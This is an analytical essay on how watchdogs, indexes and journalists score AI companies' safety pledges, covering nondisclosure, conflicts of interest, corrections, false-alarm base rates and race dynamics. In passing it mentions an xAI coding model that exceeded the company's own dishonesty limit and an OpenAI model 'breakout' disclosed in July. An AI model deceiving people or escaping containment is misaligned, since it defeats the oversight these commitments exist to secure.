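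In both cases, zero is a wrong estimate of what the company does, and it distorts the averages. The same 70 companies follow the practice in both columns, but the industry scores 42% in one and 7% in the other because disclosure differs. Nondisclosure may partly explain the 17% average for weight security, although outsiders don't know how many companies protect their weights well.

Zero is a reasonable approximation when nearly every company that follows a practice discloses it. About 95% of the same 70 companies would have to do so before a silent company's chance of following the practice fell to 10%. Zero is also reasonable when few companies follow the practice. If only 20 out of 100 did, and 60% of those disclosed it, a silent company would have a 9% chance of following it.

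The 70% is invented, and a real scorer will rarely know either number. The calculation also assumes that no company falsely claims to follow the practice. A scorer should enter "no public evidence" for a silent company rather than 48 or 68 points, because those figures describe a group, and any one company either follows the practice or doesn't.

Scorers can also leave the question out. The Future of Life Institute does not assess companies' cybersecurity investments to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. This avoids false alarms, which may explain some of Wang and colleagues' eleven zeros, but a company with very poor security loses no points for it.

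### When publishing is the promise

This arithmetic doesn't apply where a company promised to publish something, because failing to publish it breaks the promise. Seven of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators come from the pledge on public reporting, and OpenAI failed two of them, on its models' limitations and on the uses they are suited to. It also scored zero on detecting insider threats, where it had promised to have a program but not to describe it. All three results lowered OpenAI's score by the same amount, but only the two reporting failures are evidence of a broken promise. On insider threats, the researchers found no public sign of a program, which doesn't show that OpenAI lacked one.

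There is also a good case for scoring the other pledges strictly. If scorers gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, they would reward secrecy. A company that admitted it had no insider-threat program would score zero, while a rival that also had none but kept quiet might get 68%. The companies made these pledges partly to earn public trust, and a scorer who assumes the companies are keeping them grants that trust without asking for evidence.

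Economists have a related argument for assuming the worst. The companies with the best practices will disclose them to stand out, which makes the silent companies look worse, so the next best disclose theirs as well, and so on. But this works only if disclosing does a company little harm and readers can believe what it discloses. A description of a company's defenses against theft could help thieves, and outsiders would struggle to verify it.

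Giving a silent company a zero is therefore defensible, even on pledges that didn't require disclosure, as long as readers can see that the score measures disclosure.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card (its name for a system card), although it had promised to publish safety reports. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), its reports under the White House pledges were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again in Seoul.

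Google gave two explanations. On April 2 it told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

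The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, since anyone could use the model for free and the White House pledge covered public releases. Google has a better argument about timing, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote require a report but set no deadline. Read literally, they might allow a late report. But then Google could hardly ever break the promise, because a missing report could always be published later. The report is meant to tell people about the risks of a model they can already use, and this model was available for 22 days without one.

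The best verdict on the model card is "published 22 days late," because "fulfilled" would leave out the delay. Any verdict that a document is missing needs a date. "No model card" was true when Nolan and Kahn wrote on April 9, but the card came out a week later.

The six-page card also left much out, and Fortune reported that at least one expert on AI governance found its safety information "meager". Google wrote in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. A tracker that recorded only whether a card existed would have missed that Google had postponed the most important parts.

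Google also didn't say who had tested the model. In Seoul, companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing the risks of their models. Nolan and Kahn asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government testers, and got no answer. On April 28 Google added a mention of external testers to the card without naming them. PauseAI sensibly distinguishes the late report, which it says violated the spirit of one Seoul commitment, from the failure to say whether governments were involved, which it says explicitly violated another.

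The words "if at all" mean Google could have kept this promise by answering "no". The Seoul exception for risky or commercially sensitive details would hardly cover a yes-or-no answer.

Google DeepMind was more forthcoming by August 2025, when British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust. It told Fortune (2025) that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, and that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release, too late for the institute's tests to inform the decision to release it. A scorer who in April took Google's silence to mean that government testers had not seen the model beforehand would have been right about the UK institute.

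### Four unanswered questionnaires

No company has promised to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute emailed it to nine companies on April 20, 2026, and four of them (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not submit a response. Many of the questions cover information that companies seldom publish. Sixteen concern whistleblowing policies, and others concern outside testing and companies' internal use of their models.

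A company that doesn't answer the survey can lose marks both because reviewers have less evidence about its practices and because answering is itself an indicator. The four companies that didn't answer took the bottom four places in the index. Their silence didn't necessarily cause their low ranking, since companies with better practices have more reason to answer.

But answering the survey could have put Z.ai, which scored 0.88, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer and scored 0.87. If reviewers counted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, an A rather than an F for answering would add 0.4 to a company's domain score and about 0.07 to its overall score, several times the gap between the two.

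xAI's silence is probably more informative than Mistral's, because xAI had answered for the previous edition. It may have decided to stop cooperating, or it may have had nobody to fill in the form. The institute reports finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. Neither explanation would tell a reviewer whether xAI's protections for whistleblowers had become worse.

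To help reviewers interpret the silence of Chinese companies, the institute gives them an explanation of how China's laws, technical standards and policy guidance affect what companies do and disclose. Without it, reviewers might rely on assumptions from the United States and Europe, where companies are expected to set and publish their own safety policies. A Chinese company might test a model because a rule requires it and report the results only to officials. If that is common, more companies follow the practice and fewer disclose it than a Western reviewer would expect, so silence should lower the estimate less.

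This correction can go too far, because a legal requirement doesn't show that a company complied. The institute attributes the ratings of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation, but the reviewers still gave DeepSeek an F, so they didn't excuse everything on those grounds. Z.ai returned the survey under the same national laws, so those laws alone can't explain why Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

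## Whose interests shape the verdict, and how do errors spread?

Many people who publish verdicts have something to gain from them, although reviewers who misread a Chinese company's silence may not. AI companies want customers and regulators to trust them, businesses that sell security or compliance services do better when customers are worried, and advocacy groups want stricter rules. Knowing these interests can help readers decide where to look for errors, but an interest doesn't make a verdict wrong. Errors can also persist after the original is corrected, because other sites copy a verdict and don't update it.

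### Companies on their own conduct

Anthropic has a page about how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated on July 23, 2026. Anthropic says there that it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". It dropped its pause commitment in that rewrite, but it leaves this out of the summary and writes that the policy evolves "while maintaining this fundamental commitment to safety". A customer who read only this page would learn that the policy had changed, but not that any part had become weaker.

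Anthropic groups its commitments by theme on the page but doesn't state whether it kept each one, so a reader could easily miss a broken promise. Some of the wording is also noncommittal. For example, Anthropic lists nine techniques for assessing risk that it "may employ", the kind of phrase that lowers a company's score in SaferAI's ratings. The page also omits the most important part of the February rewrite, even though people would go there to check on Anthropic's promises. Anthropic wasn't hiding the change, since it announced the rewrite prominently elsewhere.

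Companies' descriptions of themselves also end up in other people's scorecards. In the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its safety framework, citing Anthropic's own survey response. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Even a scorer that is critical of AI companies can therefore be too generous to one that describes itself favorably.

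### Rankings as sales material

IBM sells AI models to businesses and has used good scores to promote them. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that the company's Granite models scored 95% on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history and 23 points ahead of the next best. In an announcement about a certificate for AI management, IBM cites a top-five rank on the same index and says that openness, transparency and certified governance together give businesses "greater confidence in adopting Granite for their most critical workloads".

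The index measures disclosure, so the 95% means IBM publishes most of what the researchers look for. The score doesn't show how the models behave under attack, which a business with critical workloads would also want to know.

IBM also prepared the first version of its own entry. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions wrote their own transparency reports in 2025, and the researchers wrote the other two. A company knows where to find its own documents, so writing its own report may have helped IBM a little. But six other companies had the same advantage, so it is unlikely to explain IBM's 23-point lead.

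IBM at least quoted a ranking it had not produced. A security company has a stronger conflict of interest if it ranks models by how easily it can attack them and also sells protection against attacks, because low scores help sell its product. Such a ranking is more credible if the company published its attacks and tested every model under the same conditions. The commercial service that logged the "removal" of OpenAI's system cards has a similar reason to make small edits sound important, although it rated that change low severity.

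### An index with a cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the same risks that it grades companies on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says that the institute has long advocated "aggressive action" against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. When the Winter 2025 edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies were "completely unregulated". That was an exaggeration, since California had enacted SB 53 two months earlier, though the law was not yet in force.

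Two of the 37 indicators measure how companies respond to the institute itself. One is whether they answered its survey, and the other is whether they endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute organized this letter, but in its description of the indicator it mentions only the kinds of people who signed. It argues that signing publicly commits a company to restraint. But a company that tests its models carefully could still think a ban is bad policy, and it would lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

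The two indicators have little effect on most of the ranking. If reviewers counted all the indicators in the domain equally, these two would make up about 3.3% of the overall score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered the survey, and no corporate leader at any of them signed the letter, so the indicators can't explain the order of the top three. But Z.ai's chief executive signed the letter and the index lists no signatories from Alibaba Cloud, so the indicators could add to any small advantage Z.ai gained over Alibaba Cloud by answering the survey.

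The panel's membership raises a harder problem. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, an advocacy group that worked on SB 53 and has publicly criticized OpenAI. Encode supported some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in 2025. The index also grades companies on their approach to safety laws, and describes OpenAI as "opposing SB 53". OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it had only submitted comments on aligning the bill with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

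Individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether Revanur graded OpenAI. If five reviewers graded a domain and one lowered OpenAI's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 by which it missed a C+. There is no evidence that this happened, and OpenAI still came second out of nine. But the institute's survey asks companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator, and the institute could publish the same information about its own reviewers.

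The institute has a good reply to the general charge of bias. Outside reviewers assign the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence they saw, so a company can point to a specific mistake. But the reviewers are less of a safeguard against slanted questions, because the institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models like its own, even though businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. Mistral is partly right, because one indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once anyone can download it. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral got an F for governance, or why it has no published safety framework despite signing the Seoul pledge to write one. Z.ai also releases open models and finished four places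 higher.

### Collecting only failures

The campaign group ControlAI describes its *Artificial Guarantees* as a collection of inconsistent statements, "shifting baseline tactics" and broken promises by AI companies and their leaders. Each entry sets "What They Say" against "What They Do", and ControlAI does not claim the collection is balanced.

Some pairs are useful. One contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with its claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If Anthropic made that promise, the release is strong evidence that the company broke it. Other pairs are not contradictions. Anthropic's chief executive can believe that AI may soon cause large-scale destruction and still oppose a particular California bill. OpenAI's Sam Altman may have changed his mind when he went from warning of "lights out for all of us"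 to worrying about effects on industries.

Even if every entry were accurate, a collection of failures couldn't show how often companies break their promises. A company that broke five promises out of 100 would look worse than one that broke three out of four. The collection is more useful as a list of leads to check.

The Midas Project both tracks companies and accuses them. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes its founder, Tyler Johnston, as its only employee and reports that the group produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of the company's history. Someone who accuses a company of breaking the law naturally makes the strongest case available, but a tracker should also record its weaknesses. Johnston did both in July 2026, when he argued that OpenAI's models had crossed the Critical threshold but also pointed out wording that might count against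 him. Still, a sole employee has no colleague to check a verdict before publication.

Interested parties are sometimes the only people tracking companies' safety commitments. The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic's White House pledges had disappeared from its website, and AI Lab Watch, whose author openly distrusts some companies, noticed that xAI had exceeded its own limit on dishonesty. Both observations were correct, and anyone could check them against the companies' documents.

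### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has questioned its critics' interests in court. By October 2025, it had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Musk, who runs its competitor xAI.

*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) gives both sides' accounts. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena. He said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53, which was still before the legislature, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Johnston said OpenAI had effectively asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public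 the Midas Project had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He wrote that he would have answered if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, and implied that Musk did not.

Kwon replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest, and that subpoenas are a standard way to find out. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the groups keep avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

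The question about funding is legitimate, because readers should know if a competitor is paying for a watchdog, and Encode had taken Musk's side on some points. But Encode says Musk doesn't fund it, and the earlier press report that Goldman cites found that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its suspicion. Concern about funding also doesn't explain a demand for a list of journalists or for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" about the company's conduct, even though he thought Musk really was "out to get us".

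Encode refused to hand over any documents and told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded. Even so, a demand like this can influence future verdicts. It takes time away from tracking, especially in an organization with one employee, and insiders may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if they think the company could obtain their names.

### A headline after its correction

On February 10, 2026, Fortune published Nolan's story about the claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. According to a note at the end, Fortune revised the story the same day to move OpenAI's denial higher, clarify what the company had meant in its safety report, and make clear in the headline that OpenAI disputed the claim.

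*OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*, an AllMind AI page for investors, seems to preserve the original headline. The full headline ends with "watchdog claims", which attributes the accusation, but "appears to have violated" sounds like a journalist's finding. The summary underneath fairly includes OpenAI's defense. It then turns an argument about the wording of a safety framework into investment advice, recommending shares in two cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, on the theory that closer scrutiny of AI will increase spending on security.

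Six days after Fortune's correction, *Regulatory Storm Clouds Gather Over OpenAI's Latest Release* (2026) described the dispute as a "potential precedent-setting legal battle" that had "erupted this week". The state's attorney general had not sued or confirmed an investigation at that point.

An article by Moynihan (2026), in *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case*, bears much less resemblance to the real events.

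| Detail | What happened | Moynihan's version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser | The Midas Project | The Center for AI Accountability |
| California's attorney general | Rob Bonta | Maria Ramirez |
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February | January 28 |
| Main allegation | OpenAI did not follow its own framework | OpenAI did not file an assessment with a state board 30 days before release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $25 million per violation |
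| OpenAI's response | "Confident in our compliance" | Declined to comment |

SB 53 requires no such filing. The article appeared on a site called Synthetic, and a language model may well have written it, although it has a byline and a short author biography. Someone searching for coverage of the dispute could count it as a second source and conclude that two watchdogs had complained.

Stating a breach as fact in a headline is sometimes justified. Drew's headline said xAI had broken its safety policy, and readers could check this by comparing two numbers xAI had published.

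### When scorecards share evidence

Scorecards that reach the same conclusion may not be independent, because some share sources. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers assign the grades. If SaferAI misread a clause, the mistake could lower a company's mark in both SaferAI's scorecard and the institute's. For its Existential Safety domain, the institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and adds newer work.

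Suppose two scorers each get 10% of their yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on 1% of questions. If half of each scorer's mistakes come from evidence they share, they will both be wrong on about 5%. Agreement between scorers is therefore weaker evidence that a verdict is right when their mistakes have a common source.

The institute's reviewers disagree with SaferAI about whether Google DeepMind or Meta has the better framework, so they aren't simply copying it. The two scorecards are therefore partly independent, and their agreement is some evidence that the scores are right, but weaker evidence than if each group had read the documents separately.

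It is also unclear how recent the shared evidence was. The institute's reviewers received their material on June 3, 2026, but its bibliography lists October 3, 2025 as the date the institute consulted SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. That date may be left over from the previous edition, since the institute says it added research published after AI Lab Watch's last update.

### Old grades in new stories

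On December 3, 2025, the day the institute released its Winter 2025 index, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind, which were their grades from the summer. Their new grades were C+ and C, as the Los Angeles Times correctly reported. The institute uses the same web address for different editions, which may explain such errors. It also means that anyone who follows the link in an old article will see later grades than the journalist did.

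The Future of Life Institute has made a similar mistake. Its Summer 2026 report gives OpenAI's grade as C in the tables and C+ in the text of the results. The C is right, and the C+ probably comes from the winter edition.

Even a new grade is somewhat out of date. In its Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute warned that the scores did not reflect three recent events, including the release of xAI's Grok 4. The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence only up to June 3, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the breakout the company disclosed in July. AI Lab Watch's scores are older still and predate Anthropic's retreat on pausing. In September 2025, ControlAI's collection still listed OpenAI's value as $80 billion, but a few weeks later an officer of Encode described OpenAI to Goldman as a "half a trillion dollar company".

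### Checks a reader can make

Readers can start by finding out who pays the scorer and whether anyone involved has ties to the companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to disclose such a tie. It states on the first page that Kevin Klyman began a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized all the scores, and that a named colleague independently reviewed his contributions. These details give a reader who distrusts the arrangement much more to question than a general assurance that there are no conflicts would.

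A verdict's reliability also depends on what evidence the scorer accepted. Readers can easily check a verdict that quotes a framework or system card, and a few minutes with the text of SB 53 would expose most of the errors in Moynihan's article. A verdict based on another scorecard inherits any errors in that scorecard, and one based on a company's survey answers is reliable only if the company answered honestly.

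A scorer should ask the company for its side before reaching a verdict. The company's answer may be self-serving, but it can correct a misunderstanding, as when Anthropic explained that it had not renounced its White House pledges. It can also give outsiders a statement to test later, as Google's answers about Deep Think did. ControlAI's format, which pairs a company's words with its deeds, has no place for the company's reply.

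The last check is whether the scorer records corrections. Fortune's note gave the date and described each change, so a reader who finds the old headline elsewhere can learn why it changed. A tracker that has published hundreds of verdicts and never corrected one has probably missed some mistakes.

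## What do mistaken verdicts do to trust and to competition between companies?

Most of a tracker's warnings can be wrong even if it judges most policy changes correctly. Suppose companies make 1,000 changes to their safety policies, of which 100 are real weakenings and 900 are harmless. A tracker that flags 90% of the weakenings and 20% of the harmless changes would issue 90 correct warnings and 180 false ones.

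| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weakening | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless change | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the tracker's 270 flags (one in three) are right, although it judged 81% of the changes correctly. Harmless changes outnumber weakenings nine to one, so a 20% error rate on harmless changes produces twice as many flags as the weakenings do. Catching every weakening would raise the share of correct flags only to 36% (100 of 280). Cutting the error rate on harmless changes to 5% would raise it to 67%.

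These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common weakenings are among the changes a tracker looks at. If half of those changes were weakenings, 82% of the same tracker's flags would be right. A service that logs every edit to a company's website mostly records harmless ones, so its flags deserve less weight than flags from someone who checks only the wording of promises, even if both are equally careful.

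The tracker looks far more reliable when it judges a change harmless, since only 10 of the 730 changes it passed were weakenings. But those 10 may be worse than the average weakening, because companies have little reason to draw attention to a serious one. Anyone who missed the footnote in which Anthropic widened the exception to its pause commitment gave the company credit for a stronger promise than it was making. An engineer might have taken a job there because of that promise, or a legislator might have seen less need for a law.

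In this example, the 10 missed breaches do as much harm as the 180 false alarms if each miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for a commitment to pause, but not for a paragraph about watermarking research. A tracker could reasonably tolerate more false alarms about pause commitments than about watermarking research.

### Do people stop listening?

Evidence from weather forecasting is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern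 states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents' beliefs about that share also didn't match the actual figure.

People can't lose trust in a source over mistakes they never notice. This probably protects trackers' reputations among the general public, who see few verdicts, but not among the journalists and officials who see many. A wrongly accused company also has good reason to publicize the mistake.

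Correcting a mistaken verdict helps the accused company less than one might hope. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another cause, such as arson. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson found that people who believed the correction of a damaging claim about a politician still thought less of the politician.

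If the same is true of AI companies, a tracker that withdraws a verdict should explain what happened. "Anthropic removed the pledges from its page by mistake and still accepts them" gives readers an explanation to replace the accusation, which "we have withdrawn this entry" does not. Even a good correction might not fully restore the company's reputation.

An experiment could directly test how mistaken verdicts affect trust by showing one group a false accusation against an AI company, a second group the accusation and its correction, and a third group neither. If trust in OpenAI fell during 2026, an opinion poll could not show how much of the fall came from disputed verdicts and how much from the July breakout or the California lawsuit.

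### Distrust that a company earned

Some loss of trust is an intended result of tracking. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, readers who trusted xAI's promises less afterwards were responding to accurate information. But if someone had concluded from Anthropic's missing web page that the company had renounced its pledges to the White House, the resulting distrust would have come from a mistake.

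Many cases involve both justified and unjustified distrust. A reader can separate them by setting aside the part of the verdict that the evidence doesn't support and seeing how much distrust the rest justifies. For example, the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company did not show that it had followed its framework. A reader should therefore trust the framework less than before, but has no grounds for treating OpenAI as a proven lawbreaker.

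A company that has been wrongly accused of breaking a safety commitment can point to that mistake when it is accused again. This defense sounds more convincing when more of a tracker's flags are wrong. It mainly helps companies that do break their promises, since the others need a defense less often.

### How a verdict gets into a rival's policy

Some safety frameworks make one company's safeguards depend on another's. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in an area of risk if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It reasons that the rival would already have made the world more dangerous, and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce that danger.

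OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this sentence, which leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a system. It must also judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to support that claim. Under these conditions, OpenAI could not loosen its rules just because a watchdog gave a rival an F.

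A false alarm could still do damage, because OpenAI has limited means of confirming what happens inside another company. The last condition also depends on OpenAI having accurate information about the rival. Suppose the strength of safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 85 and its rival at 80. If OpenAI wrongly believed the rival was at 50, it could drop to 60 and think it was still more careful than the rival, when it was actually 20 points behind. If the rival had a similar clause, it could then cite OpenAI's real reduction as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

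Verdicts could also affect OpenAI's decisions through a less prominent passage, which doesn't require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement. Under this passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including "any public evidence of the safeguards applied", when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If a rival protects its models well but says little about it, the baseline risk might look high, and OpenAI's own safeguards might then seem more adequate than they are.

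OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level, so OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds then. A false alarm about a single competitor could also release Anthropic from one of its two duties to delay, since that duty applies only if all its most advanced rivals are careful.

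Even without any clause, verdicts can influence companies through the people those companies want to hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how this works in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

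Amodei has an interest in this account because it justifies his company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on accurate information. If a tracker wrongly reports that a company has dropped a practice, the company loses recruits over something it still does. If the tracker misses a breach, the company keeps attracting recruits with a practice it has abandoned, and its rivals learn that they can attract recruits without actually following the practice.

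Other companies can get a false impression of how much a practice matters to recruiting even when a tracker makes no mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may create this impression by praising a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He thinks the effects are usually good. His bigger objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence by staying near the front, while the safety standard it sets is still badly inadequate.

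### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how one false alarm can change a company's behavior. Companies A and B each either hold back a model until its safeguards are ready or race ahead. Higher numbers are better for the company that gets them.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

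Both companies do best if both hold back, but a company that holds back alone gets its worst result. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better for A if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

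Suppose A starts out 80% confident in B. It expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. Then the tracker from the start of this section reports that B has broken its promise. The tracker would do this 20% of the time if B were holding back and 90% of the time if it weren't, so the probability that B is holding back falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 47%.

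A now expects about 1.9 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. A reasoned correctly and allowed for the tracker's false alarms, but one report was still enough to change its decision.

The verdict can even be self-fulfilling. B knows that it kept its promise, but also knows that A has read the report and will probably race. If B can still change course, it will race too, because 2 is better than 0. An observer who looked only at the result would conclude that the tracker had been right about B.

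Without the tracker, A always holds back, and the chance that both companies do so is 80%. With it, the chance falls to 64%, even if B sticks to its original plan. A still benefits from the tracker, because it is much less likely to hold back alone (2% instead of 20%), and its expected payoff rises from 3.2 to 3.4. If B keeps its promise, the tracker lowers B's expected payoff from 4 to 3.2, because a false alarm will make A race one time in five.

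The game assumes that the payoffs are known, that each company cares only about its own, and that A knows the tracker's error rates but has no other information about B. The assumption that A has no other information is the least realistic, since people move between AI companies and talk. An earlier good record would also reduce the effect of a false alarm. If the tracker had already cleared B once, and B's conduct hadn't changed since, A's confidence would have risen to 97%. A false alarm would then lower it only to 88%, and A would continue to hold back.

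### What if a tracker is needed to keep companies honest?

In the stag hunt, a company that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. If racing alone were worth 5 instead, B would do better by racing than by holding back with A, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. B would race if A held back no matter what. But if A raced whenever the tracker flagged B, B could expect 3.2 from holding back and only 2.3 from racing, so the threat would deter B from racing. A would also be tempted to race, so it has a reason to make this bargain only if the companies expect to face the same choice repeatedly.

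Edward Green and Robert Porter analyzed a bargain of this kind in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Members of a cartel agree to limit production, but they can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price can fall because somebody cheated or because customers bought less. In Green and Porter's model, the members start a price war whenever the price drops below a certain level, and return to cooperation after a set period. Nobody cheats, but price wars still happen because weak demand can also push the price below that level. If the members ignored low prices on the grounds that no one had cheated, somebody would soon start cheating.

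The parallel with cartels suggests that deterrence requires some unfair punishment, and that ignoring every disputed verdict would be a mistake. It also suggests that punishments should end. A company that loosens its safeguards in response to a verdict could do so for a fixed period, but OpenAI's clause doesn't say when the company would tighten its safeguards again. Cartel members have an easier task because they all see the same price. AI companies read several scorecards that disagree, so one company may not know which verdict another is reacting to.

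Forgiveness helps too. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod studied repeated games in which a player's move sometimes comes out wrong. Two players who copy each other's last move can get stuck retaliating after a single error. They do better if they sometimes let an apparent betrayal pass. An AI company could do this by asking a rival for an explanation before changing its own policy.

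Numerical measures can still produce false alarms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on training based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI does, which lowers log-perplexity per token.

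Suppose OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each have a total prediction error of 84 on the same passage. If OpenAI's model splits the passage into 112 tokens, its error per token is 84 / 112 = 0.75, and if Anthropic's splits it into 140, its error per token is 0.60. With a limit of 0.68, Anthropic would appear to have broken the agreement and OpenAI would not, although the two models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, and Pachocki said that the limits should also use other measurements.

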